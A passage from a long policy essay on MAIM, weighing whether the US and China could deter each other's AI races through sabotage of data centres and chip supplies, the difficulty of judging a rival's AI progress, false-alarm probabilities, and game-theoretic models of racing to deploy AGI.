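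Attacks on the supply of new chips caused delays nearly ten times as long in the model, but only if they came early. By the time there was clear evidence of dangerous AI, the defender would already have installed most of the computing power it needed. Attacking both the existing computers and the supply caused substantial delays until later in the race. The longest delays came from destroying new data centres as they opened, which would mean fighting a long war.

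The defending government could nearly cancel the effect of the combined attack by giving nine-tenths of the surviving computing power to its leading developer. After a weaker attack on chip supplies alone, that developer could end up with more computing power than it would otherwise have had. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* puts the likely delay at roughly one to five years, and at no more than three if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence.

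These figures rest on uncertain forecasts, and the model leaves out cyberattacks and the loss of skilled people. If they are roughly right, sabotage can't hold AI back indefinitely. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on a more stable arrangement with proper verification. A delay of one to five years could be long enough to reach that agreement, provided the states were not at war during that time.

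An attack that delayed the United States by a year would also turn its six-month lead into a six-month deficit, unless China slowed down too. The United States would then have the same motive for sabotage that China had before. Delaney expects that China would provoke escalation if it disabled American AI while racing ahead with its own, but thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on itself.

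### Dispersed and hardened projects

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a developer that expected sabotage could spread a training run over many sites, conceal some of them, or build underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these measures take time and money that the developer would otherwise spend on better AI. If it went ahead with them anyway and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least learn that its intentions were hostile.

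The argument that threats of sabotage would slow a leader is convincing, since even a failed threat would slow a leader that had to guard against it. The argument that a leader's precautions reveal its intentions is weaker. Developers have ordinary reasons to improve their security, such as stopping criminals from stealing their models, and a leader that only wanted to protect itself would take many of the same precautions as one that wanted to dominate. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself asks governments to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors, and it is hard to see how a developer could keep out terrorists and spies while remaining open to a rival state's saboteurs.

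Poor security may also make sabotage less necessary. According to Wildeford and Delaney, China could very likely steal an American model now if it wanted to. A follower that can steal the leader's models may never fall far enough behind to need to destroy them. In a comment on their article, a defender of MAIM replied that theft is arguably a form of MAIM, because it too reduces the gap. The thief would still need enough computing power to use the stolen model, and China has much less than the United States.

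### Whether losing the project is enough of a threat

A threat to wreck a project may not deter a state from starting it. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND argue that a state that stops voluntarily loses its programme, which is essentially what it would lose to sabotage. David Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would harm a determined rival enough to keep it from racing.

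Suppose superintelligence would be worth 10 to the leader if it got there alone, and racing costs 1. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage destroys the project. Racing is then worth

(1 − *s*) × 10 − 1

If stopping is worth nothing, the leader keeps racing unless *s* is above 90%. But if stopping brings an agreement under which both sides develop AI slowly, and the leader values that agreement at 6, it stops once *s* passes 30%. Suppose sabotage only delays the project, which is still worth 5 when it finishes late. Racing is then worth 9 − 5 × *s*, and the leader prefers the agreement only when *s* is above 60%.

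| What the leader gets by stopping | Stops if sabotage would destroy the project and is likelier than | Stops if sabotage would only delay the project and is likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | Never stops |
| An agreement worth 6 | 30% | 60% |

The critics are right if governments are offered nothing in return for restraint. MAIM looks better as a way to push two reluctant governments towards a deal, which is how Hendrycks and Khoja defend it. They argue that wary rivals would never accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations, and that the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to develop one.

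They also think the threat would do some good against a rival determined to race whatever the consequences. If using particularly dangerous methods would provoke sabotage, those methods would be less attractive, and the rival might choose safer ones. That seems plausible if the safer methods are nearly as fast, but such a rival will not choose them if they are much slower.

### Whether anyone would dare

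A threat also has to be believable, and sabotaging a nuclear power's most important technology would be dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders, knowing this, might ignore the threat.

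Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American policy for the opposite purpose. American generals have indicated that they could use nuclear weapons in response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying exactly where the line is. No rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, and Hendrycks and Khoja take this as evidence that red lines can deter even when they are vague. But if the warning has protected the grid, it might also protect data centres by deterring the sabotage on which MAIM depends. The example therefore weakens their case that rivals would carry out such sabotage.

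Escalating gradually partly solves the problem of making threats credible. A state has options between doing nothing and bombing a data centre, and a minor act of sabotage would show that it was serious while leaving time for talks. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Americans might take its actions more seriously than its words. Small steps are believable because they risk little, but for the same reason they may not change the leader's plans.

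The saboteur also has to decide when to act. A nuclear attack is a single unmistakable event, but a leader in AI could expand its computing gradually and never give its rivals an obvious moment to object. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. Abecassis replies that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if those projections are wrong. Even a year might not be long for a cautious government that had to notice the change, agree on what it meant and then issue a series of escalating warnings.

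Rehman and his colleagues also worry that a state with poor intelligence might attack prematurely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that frightened governments could attack without a doctrine, but a doctrine might still make attacks more common if it led governments to prepare plans they would otherwise lack and to regard using them as normal.

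Analysts disagree about whether governments would regard sabotage as normal. Rehman and colleagues call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is self-defence against a rival's aggressive bid for total dominance. They expect opinion to shift in their favour as officials grasp what is at stake, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. There are some signs of such a shift. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, says that the idea of bombing data centres is "taking hold in capitals around the world", though he considers it irresponsible.

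### Whether the leader would give way

If China did act, Delaney thinks the United States would probably back down, because Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. A settlement that left both countries intact would also satisfy most American aims. The president might avoid humiliation by presenting the slowdown as a decision about safety.

But a president might also find it impossible to give in to an attack. Wildeford and Delaney write that the United States could refuse by committing in advance to massive retaliation, hardening its AI projects, and concealing their progress so that China would not know where or when to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without a clear understanding about red lines.

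The trade disputes give some reason to think that Delaney's 60% is too high. Under pressure over minerals in October 2025, Washington gave up a new rule but kept its main chip controls, and halting its most advanced AI project would be a far greater concession than giving up either. This is weak evidence, though, because the prospect of nuclear war is far more frightening than a shortage of magnets.

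If the United States expected to back down, it would have good reason not to race openly and might race in secret instead. China would then lose the visibility that MAIM depends on. An agreement reached under threat would therefore last only as long as each side could check what the other was doing.

Even someone who expected MAIM to work might not want it. Delaney compares three outcomes: a nuclear war that begins with sabotage, a joint slowdown, and an unopposed American race to superintelligence. Someone who thinks nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who thinks the safety problem is easy and that a nuclear war would nearly end civilisation would prefer that China not interfere with the American race.

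### What "mutual" means between unequal rivals

MAIM is mutual only if each side can disable the other's project. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* calls a large American attack on Chinese computing enormously difficult, and a Chinese attack on American computing almost infeasible. China would have to destroy significantly more targets than the United States would, and its armed forces are less able to fight far from home. The attack would also damage the supply of Nvidia chips that China's own developers buy or smuggle. If the United States retaliated in kind, China would probably end up further behind.

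A physical attack that China cannot carry out adds nothing to the 60% chance of success in Delaney's second claim, so that estimate has to rest mostly on covert sabotage. If the chance is really 30%, the overall probability of MAIM falls from 25% to about 13%.

The two countries are less unequal in spying and hacking than in military force, because good spies and hackers cost far less than a fleet and American developers are not well protected. But a cyberattack often works only once, because it reveals the weakness it exploited, and a few serious incidents would lead developers to isolate their most important systems and screen their staff. A leader with better AI may also become better at finding its own weaknesses. The follower's ability to sabotage is therefore probably greatest early on, when it has the least evidence that sabotage is necessary.

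If only the leader can carry out the threat, MAIM no longer restrains the leader. The United States could block any Chinese bid for superintelligence and pursue its own without much fear of sabotage, so MAIM would protect a bid for dominance instead of preventing one. China would also have less reason to cooperate, since a country gains little from opening its data centres to inspectors if its rival can ignore its objections.

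Nuclear weapons make the two sides less unequal at the highest levels of escalation. The United States might be able to destroy many Chinese data centres, but it could not be sure of surviving China's response, so an American threat to bomb them is also hard to believe. The leader can best use its advantage in covert operations, which can harm the other side without forcing it to choose between war and humiliation.

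A follower without good covert options may become more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. This is the best argument for keeping the leader somewhat vulnerable. It would be a large concession, because the leader would have to give its rival a power that the rival could not get for itself. The leader might agree if it feared a desperate attack more than losing its lead, but no government has said that it would.

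### Data centres under fire in the Gulf

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. TechRadar reports that the missile strikes knocked some American military capabilities offline, but doesn't specify which ones or for how long.

The attack shows that a state will bomb commercial data centres, which critics of MAIM had described as far outside accepted behaviour. It also shows that a country with far weaker AI and armed forces than the United States can damage American companies' data centres within its range. An American company that builds abroad may be giving a nearby rival a means of retaliation it would otherwise lack.

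But the strikes are weaker evidence about MAIM than one might expect from their targets. Iran was already at war, as were most of the states that attacked nuclear sites, and it seems to have been hitting whatever enemy targets it could reach. There is no sign that it wanted to stop anyone from building a better model. Most of the largest American training sites are in the United States, far beyond the range of Iranian missiles.

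### What the CNAS report recommends

The best-known discussion of such attacks in 2026 cast the United States as the worried follower. *Superpowers and AGI*, published by Stokes on August 27, divides the emergence of AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is on the verge of getting it, only that country has it, and both have it. An attack in the second phase would aim to prevent AGI, while one in the third would have to take away a capability that the rival could already use to defend itself or hit back. The phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, so a government might not know which kind of attack it was considering.

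None of the report's nine recommendations is to attack Chinese data centres. The closest is the scenario exercise, which would "test when and how the United States might intervene" against Chinese development of AGI. Stokes also advises the government to prepare to copy or steal Chinese AGI, track the inputs to AGI, and create diplomatic channels with China that have AGI on the agenda. Trump and Xi had already told their representatives in May to set up a channel for talks on AI.

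The body of the report discusses cyberattacks and bombing, including attacks before China reaches AGI. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the remark that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." According to TechRadar, Stokes also says that bombing would cross a major threshold. At an online event a week after publication, he said that agencies including the Defense Department should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. So he wants the government to be ready to make the decision, but he is not calling for bombing.

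Much of the coverage blurred this. Wilkins began by joking that Stokes's idea was simply to bomb the competition. An AI-generated entry in an OECD incident database, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), attributes the proposal to the think tank as a whole, but CNAS (2025) states that it takes no institutional positions and that its publications reflect only their authors' views. The entry does not represent the OECD's official views. Some critics objected even to planning for strikes. William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, said that bombing data centres over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness".

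The report also gives some reason to doubt that MAIM already describes the world. Stokes recommends an exercise to find out when and how the American government might act to stop a rival's AGI, and there would be less need for one if the government had a settled plan. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely prepare to disrupt rivals, and that nobody has yet crossed the red line of fully automated research. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that the absence of known sabotage so far is not evidence either way about whether MAIM is in force.

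The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, treated the report as advocating strikes. It stressed that CNAS's founders included Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official on Asia, and warned that the think tank's "extreme ideas" could become official policy. It also argued that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers or chip plants could be labelled a strategic threat. This is nearly the opposite of the change in norms that Hendrycks and Khoja expect. The newspaper said China would not let the "fantasy" succeed, but it did not threaten to sabotage American AI in return.

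## Judging how far a rival has got

A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's project once it reaches a certain capability has to be able to tell when that happens. Suppose China warned that it would disable any American developer whose AI systems did all of its research. If the developer could cross that line without Beijing noticing, it would have little reason to stop. If Beijing wrongly believed that the developer had crossed it, China would attack a company that had obeyed. Milder threats have the same problem. A government that planned to tighten its chip controls whenever a rival came within three months of its own developers would need to know the gap to within a few weeks, but current estimates of the American lead range from about three to nine months.

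### What outsiders can see

Chips are the obvious thing to count, because Nvidia designs many of the best ones and governments license many of the sales. But a country may not be using the chips it has bought, as with the H200s held up in Hong Kong, and it may be using others that it rented abroad or smuggled in. It is also hard to tell what chips are for. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service.

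Satellites can photograph data centres under construction, which gives a rival early warning of how much computing power a country will have. The images can't show whether the owner will use that power to train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, and the mix changes quickly. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate of how OpenAI and Anthropic together divide their computing. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 67% in early 2024 and is projected to take 7% by late 2026, while the later stages of training are projected to rise from 5% to 55%. An analyst still using the 2024 proportions would badly misjudge how a new site will be used.

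Power use is a rough guide to how much computing a site does, but only for someone who knows what chips are inside. If one country's chips need twice as much electricity for the same work, its 500-megawatt site does only as much computing as a 250-megawatt site with the more efficient chips. National electricity totals are an even rougher guide. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that China lacks the advanced chips to use the rest for AI.

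Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states also collect information on what a rival's AI scientists are doing. It would be useful to know, for example, that a group of leading researchers had moved to a closed site. But the moves that get noticed tend to be unusual. Several prominent researchers, including the head of Moonshot, have returned to China from the United States, but Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did in 2025.

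Released models are the best evidence of a rival's progress because anyone can test them. But they show what a developer could do some months ago, and a follower's models also partly reflect the leader's abilities. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American work. Chinese developers copy American models' outputs, reuse methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy the same specialised training data. A strong Chinese model is therefore good evidence that China can follow closely, but much weaker evidence that it is about to overtake.

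### Estimating a rival's training runs

For years, analysts estimated how advanced a model was from the number of calculations its developer used to train it. This worked tolerably well while each new model needed far more computing than the last. In 2025 OpenAI broke the pattern with GPT-5, which took less pretraining than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI's estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

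The figures that Anthropic released on December 4, 2026 cast more doubt on judging a rival's capability by its training compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders' estimates have typically been too high. Kaplan's co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point that day and credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

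*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train this year would take a sixth of that next year and a thirty-sixth the year after. Errors in the rate compound, so an analyst who assumed a threefold yearly improvement would overestimate the computing needed after two years by a factor of four.

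Overestimates of this kind make missed warnings more likely. An Epoch AI analyst told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ operations would use at least 200,000 chips. By the same arithmetic, a run of 10²⁶ might need only 20,000, which a state could more easily hide among ordinary data centres. A leader relying on a chip shortage to keep its follower far behind could also misjudge how many chips the follower needs.

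A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Someone pointed out in reply that the disclosure covered only "most" models, so the largest ones could have used more. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments as well as for the final training run. A rival's total stock of chips therefore remains a useful sign of how fast it can do research, though a poor sign of what it has already built.

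OpenAI has proposed a different measure, *pretraining loss*, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI publishes its own figures and admits that they show competitors more clearly where it stands. Since early 2026, OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Cotra and Denain (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Its scores on capability tests have not sped up nearly as much, so accurate loss figures might still mislead a rival government into thinking that an intelligence explosion had begun.

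Loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, but o3 was much more capable, scoring 149 to GPT-4.5's 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A government that went by loss alone would have worried more about GPT-4.5.

### Models and research that stay inside

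The same release gave outsiders their first good evidence of how far Anthropic's private models are ahead of its public ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the company's index, while an internal model from November scored 186.3. Anthropic's best public score rose by 9.5 points between June and November. At that rate, the 6.9-point gap equals three to four months of progress. An internal model from September had already scored higher than the one Anthropic released in November.

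A Chinese developer that compared itself with public American models could think it was six months behind when it was nine or ten, unless it had equally good unreleased models of its own. Knowing that the gap might be wider than it looked would probably make Beijing more anxious.

Even after a model is released, outsiders may not learn what caused an advance. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the sudden jump in capability with Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers rather than to help from AI, but said it could not publish the details that would prove this. The cause matters to a rival because AI that improves AI could produce many such jumps, while a clever idea may produce just one.

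The hardest thing to judge is how far a company has automated its research, and Hendrycks and Khoja want to put MAIM's main red line there. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public tests cannot show this. The non-profit METR tried to find out using about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

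Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. The assessment explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR also found that Anthropic's own public risk report had understated the acceleration.

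Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research works much like a red line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it only "plausible" that the company's July models had crossed this threshold. A foreign intelligence service has little chance of being sure if even invited inspectors could not be.

Careful outsiders with no secrets to protect also disagree about what the public scores show. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that, on public models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, nostalgebraist sees the acceleration in the public scores too but doubts that AI research assistants caused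 it. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic may simply have made the same gain a year later. If so, the speed-up is a one-off and no cause for alarm.

### Arnold's objection to MAIM

Arnold, a political scientist, argues that problems like these undermine MAIM, because a state must recognise a dangerous project in time to sabotage it. He names four separate failures.

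States may misjudge a rival's progress by watching the wrong things. Arnold thinks MAIM relies too heavily on computing power, chips and data centres, when new algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from less data could matter as much. He cites DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though they had been following Chinese AI closely. Anthropic's December figures support this point more strongly than any evidence he had when he wrote.

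Progress may also be so fast that a developer makes a breakthrough and uses it before its rival understands what happened. Abecassis raised the same worry about intelligence recursion. It is less serious if the change takes months or years.

Arnold's next worry is that development will be spread over too many places to watch, since the United States alone has at least a dozen advanced developers. This seems the weakest of the four worries for now, because only a few companies lead the field and a rival could concentrate on watching them. It would become more serious if cheaper training let more developers catch up.

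Spying can itself cause a conflict. A spy who learns how advanced a rival's model is will probably also learn how to build it, so the victim can't tell monitoring from theft. Anthropic made its redactions because of the same difficulty, in a friendlier setting. Each side would also have reason to spread false information to make its own progress look slower. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI systems will one day verify what a data centre is doing without exposing its secrets, but Arnold objects that such tools may not exist until after the critical moment.

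A defender of MAIM could reply that intelligence services need only rough knowledge. To deter a bid for dominance, China would need a fair chance of noticing a project that employs thousands of people and uses billions of dollars' worth of chips, but not an American model's exact score. In the earlier example of a leader choosing between racing and an agreement worth 6, the leader stopped once the chance of losing its project to sabotage passed 30%. If sabotage works 60% of the time when the rival tries it, the rival has to detect the project only slightly more than half the time.

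This answers the worry about missed warnings well, but it does not deal with false alarms. Suppose the rival detects a real project 60% of the time, so that racing is worth 0.64 × 10 − 1 = 5.4. The leader would rather have the agreement, worth 6. But if there is a 15% chance that the rival will wrongly think the leader is cheating and wreck everything, the agreement is worth only 5.1, and the leader races. Deterrence works by treating a rival that holds back better than one that doesn't, and poor intelligence makes this difficult. Rough estimates are also least useful when the rival is close to the red line, which is when they matter most. An estimate that could be wrong by three months is fine while the rival is two years away, but nearly useless when it is two months away.

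### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate warning sign will usually be a false alarm if the thing it warns of is rare. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of being near a decisive breakthrough in any given quarter. A warning sign, such as the sudden transfer of chips and senior staff to a closed site, appears in 90% of quarters when a breakthrough is near and in 10% of quarters when it isn't.

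Out of 1,000 such quarters, 20 come just before a breakthrough, and the sign appears in 18 of them. It also appears in 98 of the other 980. The chance that a given warning is real is therefore

(0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 18 ÷ 116 ≈ 16%

About five in six warnings are false. The answer depends heavily on how likely the breakthrough seemed beforehand.

| Chance of a breakthrough before any warning | After one warning | After two independent warnings |
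|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 62% |
| 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 30% | 79% | 97% |

A second warning sign helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, but warning signs in AI are often not independent. Arnold's national cloud service would explain the chip purchases, the new data centres and the rising power use, so all three signs together might be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

The first column is also mostly opinion, because nobody has seen a decisive breakthrough and so nobody knows how often they happen. Two analysts could agree about every photograph and intercepted message and still reach estimates of 16% and 79%. Karl Mueller, in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, argues that peace depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Qian thinks anxiety already distorts American beliefs about China, leading people to mistake Chinese ambitions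 for achievements and treat single examples as typical.

### Which mistake costs more

A government that has received a warning should compare what it would lose by ignoring a real one with what it would lose by attacking. If sabotage would certainly work, attacking makes sense when

chance that the warning is real × loss from ignoring it > cost of attacking

For a follower that fears permanent subordination, the loss from a rival's breakthrough might be 100. If sabotage and the resulting retaliation would mean a loss of 10, it should attack whenever the chance that the rival is near a breakthrough is above 10%. Even a careful, well-informed follower should therefore attack on a 16% warning, although five out of six such attacks would hit a rival that was nowhere near a breakthrough.

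A leader usually has less to fear from missing a warning, because it starts ahead and may be able to recover. The United States kept its lead after being surprised by the Soviet bomb in 1949 and by DeepSeek's R1 in 2025. If missing a real warning would set the leader back only 20 units and attacking would set it back 10, it should wait until the chance that the warning is right passes 50%. It would hold off after the first warning and attack after a second, independent one.

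False alarms also affect the two sides differently. A leader that overestimates its follower is more likely to tighten export controls or speed up its own work than to use military force. Such a mistake, like the American alarm over Kimi K3 in July, does little harm unless the leader skips safety work in response. A follower that sabotages a stronger power because of a false alarm reveals its access to the other side's networks, gives up any hope of an agreement, and faces retaliation from an opponent better able to harm it. The follower therefore has more to lose from both false alarms and missed warnings, and its fear of missing a warning may still push it to act on weak evidence.

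This gives the leader some reason to let the follower see more. If the follower's analysts could cut the rate of false warnings from 10% to 1%, a warning would be correct about 65% of the time instead of 16%, and far fewer quiet quarters would end in an attack.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

Two chapters in the Perry World House and RAND collection draw opposite conclusions about speed. Sarah Kreps argues that the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives is the dangerous one, because states know that something important is coming but can't tell what their rivals have or what they would tolerate. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would rather get through this period quickly, with enough openness for the main governments to track each other's progress using published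 tests, computing use and energy use. AGI could then help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret their moves.

Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because companies in a tight race cut corners. He says that in 2023 companies sometimes held a new model back for many months, but by 2025 outsiders had only days or weeks to test one. Security also suffers, which makes theft easier. A state that believed its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent might also feel that it had to strike first.

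The warning example gives Kreps some support. A rate of 98 false alarms per 1,000 quarters would produce about six in 15 years, the shortest wait for AGI that she assumes, and each could start a war by mistake. It would produce only about one between September 2025, when the chapters appeared, and the end of 2027, when Brundage expected AI to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people.

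But in a fast race each alarm is harder to check. If checking a warning takes six months and the rival is moving at twice its old pace, the rival will meanwhile make as much progress as it used to make in a year. A real breakthrough in any given quarter also becomes more likely, which makes governments readier to believe the signs they see. Most of the benefit that Kreps describes comes from openness, and states could be open without hurrying. She also relies on computing use as one of the main signs of progress, and it has become a less reliable sign since she wrote. Brundage has the stronger argument, though a slow race conducted in secret could be as bad as Kreps fears.

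Barnett and Scher mention two ways to make rivals easier to judge without going faster. One is modelled on the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory. Such flights would reveal buildings and power lines, which satellites mostly show already, but nothing about algorithms. The other is for countries to cut back their AI capabilities and infrastructure so that a dash for dominance would take longer. That would give slow intelligence services more time to notice, but the leader would have the most to give up.

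## Threatening to hit back after an attack

A government may notice an attack on its own data centres even if it can't tell how close its rival is to superintelligence. It can therefore threaten to retaliate without judging how advanced anyone's AI is. This is deterrence by punishment, which the nuclear powers have relied on since the Cold War, whereas MAIM relies mainly on denial. Analysts disagree about whether such a threat would calm a rivalry between a leader and a follower in AI or make a first strike more tempting.

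### What a first strike has to be worth

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a short version of the case for stability. A nuclear power is considering a first strike to destroy its rival's weapons. If peace counts as zero, the strike makes sense only when victory is worth more than

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) ÷ *π*

Here *V*\* is the smallest prize that justifies the strike, *I* is the cost of the strike itself, *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's weapons before the rival can use them, and *D* is the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails.

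Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, *V*\* is (1 + 10) ÷ 0.9, or about 12. If it has a 10% chance, *V*\* is (1 + 90) ÷ 0.1, or 910. Doubling *D*, the damage from retaliation, roughly doubles the threshold *V*\* in each case, but hiding the weapons well enough to cut the chance of success from 90% to 10% makes it about 75 times higher.

This helps a weaker state. Suppose its retaliation would do a tenth as much damage, so that *D* is 10, but a first strike would have only a 10% chance of destroying its weapons. The attacker's threshold is then 100. For a state with ten times the firepower but exposed weapons, the threshold is only 12. A follower can therefore deter an attack without matching the leader, as long as it has weapons that the leader can't find.

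### Why Tan thinks the AGI race lacks this protection

In Tan's model of the AGI race, the dangerous act is deploying AGI before it is safe, rather than bombing or hacking a rival. The symbol *π* now stands for the chance that the AGI is *aligned*, meaning that its goals are compatible with human welfare. If it isn't aligned, there is a catastrophe and each side loses *D*. If it is, the two sides divide its value *V*, and the second mover gets a share *S*.

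- The side that deploys first can expect (1 − *S*) × *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*.
- The side that follows can expect *S* × *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D*.

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − *π*) × *D*, is the same for both, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Going first is better whenever *V* is above

*I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*) × *π*)

With *I* at 1, even odds of alignment and nothing for the second mover, this threshold is 2, whether the loss from a catastrophe is 100 or a million. But if that loss is 100, deploying has a positive expected value for the state that does it only if *V* is above (1 + 50) ÷ 0.5 = 102. Tan calls the range from 2 to 102 the "suicide region". Within it, each state hurries to deploy an AGI that it expects to do it more harm than good, because it expects coming second to be even worse. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a short article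 making the same argument, places Washington and Beijing in this region already.

A larger catastrophe makes the region wider. If *D* is 200, it runs from 2 to 202. Tan therefore doubts that a *warning shot*, a serious accident short of total disaster, would slow the race by itself, and it could even speed the race up. If *D* is 100, a state that thinks its own AGI is 5 percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's gains an extra 0.05 × 100 = 5 from going first. That is more than the cost of deploying, so the state would rather go first even if the AGI were worth nothing.

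### How far the argument depends on its assumptions

Tan sets the second mover's share close to zero, on the view that the winner would dominate its rival in every field. So far, however, followers have stayed within months of the leader and learned a good deal from its models. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone too close together for the first to reshape the world order. A RAND report calls an early AGI lead that grows into lasting dominance a *decisive economic advantage*, as distinct from a temporary head start. IAPS argues that automated AI research could turn a small lead into that kind of dominance, because chip production and algorithms could still improve many times over.

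But Tan's result holds even if the second mover gets a fairly large share of the value. If that share is a quarter, the threshold for racing only rises from 2 to 4, and if it is 40%, the threshold rises to 10. With the numbers above, the suicide region disappears only when the share reaches about 49.5%.

Tan's conclusion depends more on a different assumption, that the rival will deploy if the state waits. Tan acknowledges that the model starts with the race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as the default. Tan contrasts it with an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before the race begins and a large enough danger can keep both from racing.

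Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability *r* if the state waits, that nobody suffers a catastrophe if neither deploys, and that the second mover gets nothing. Deploying is then worthwhile only if *V* is above

(*I* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *π*) × *D*) ÷ *π*

| Chance that the rival deploys if the state waits | Prize needed to justify deploying |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 50% | 52 |
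| 0% | 102 |

This formula gives Tan's result for the race if the rival is certain to deploy, and the result for a nuclear first strike if the rival is certain to wait. The danger of catastrophe therefore restrains each side only to the extent that it thinks the other might wait.

A threat of retaliation could help here, because the harm would fall only on the state that deployed and so would not cancel out. Tan uses the same logic in proposing that developers put up money they would lose if they deployed without a safety certificate. If the rival were sure to retaliate with harm worth 50, the threshold would rise from 2 to 102, even if the rival were certain to deploy. But the follower would have to be able to retaliate after the leader had a working AGI, and Tan assumes that it couldn't.

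### What a weaker nuclear power keeps

In his chapter in the Perry World House and RAND collection, Fearon mainly argues that the threat of nuclear retaliation could still deter a state with AGI. He thinks AGI is unlikely to undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is that a state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To avoid retaliation, a state with AGI would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one from reaching its target.

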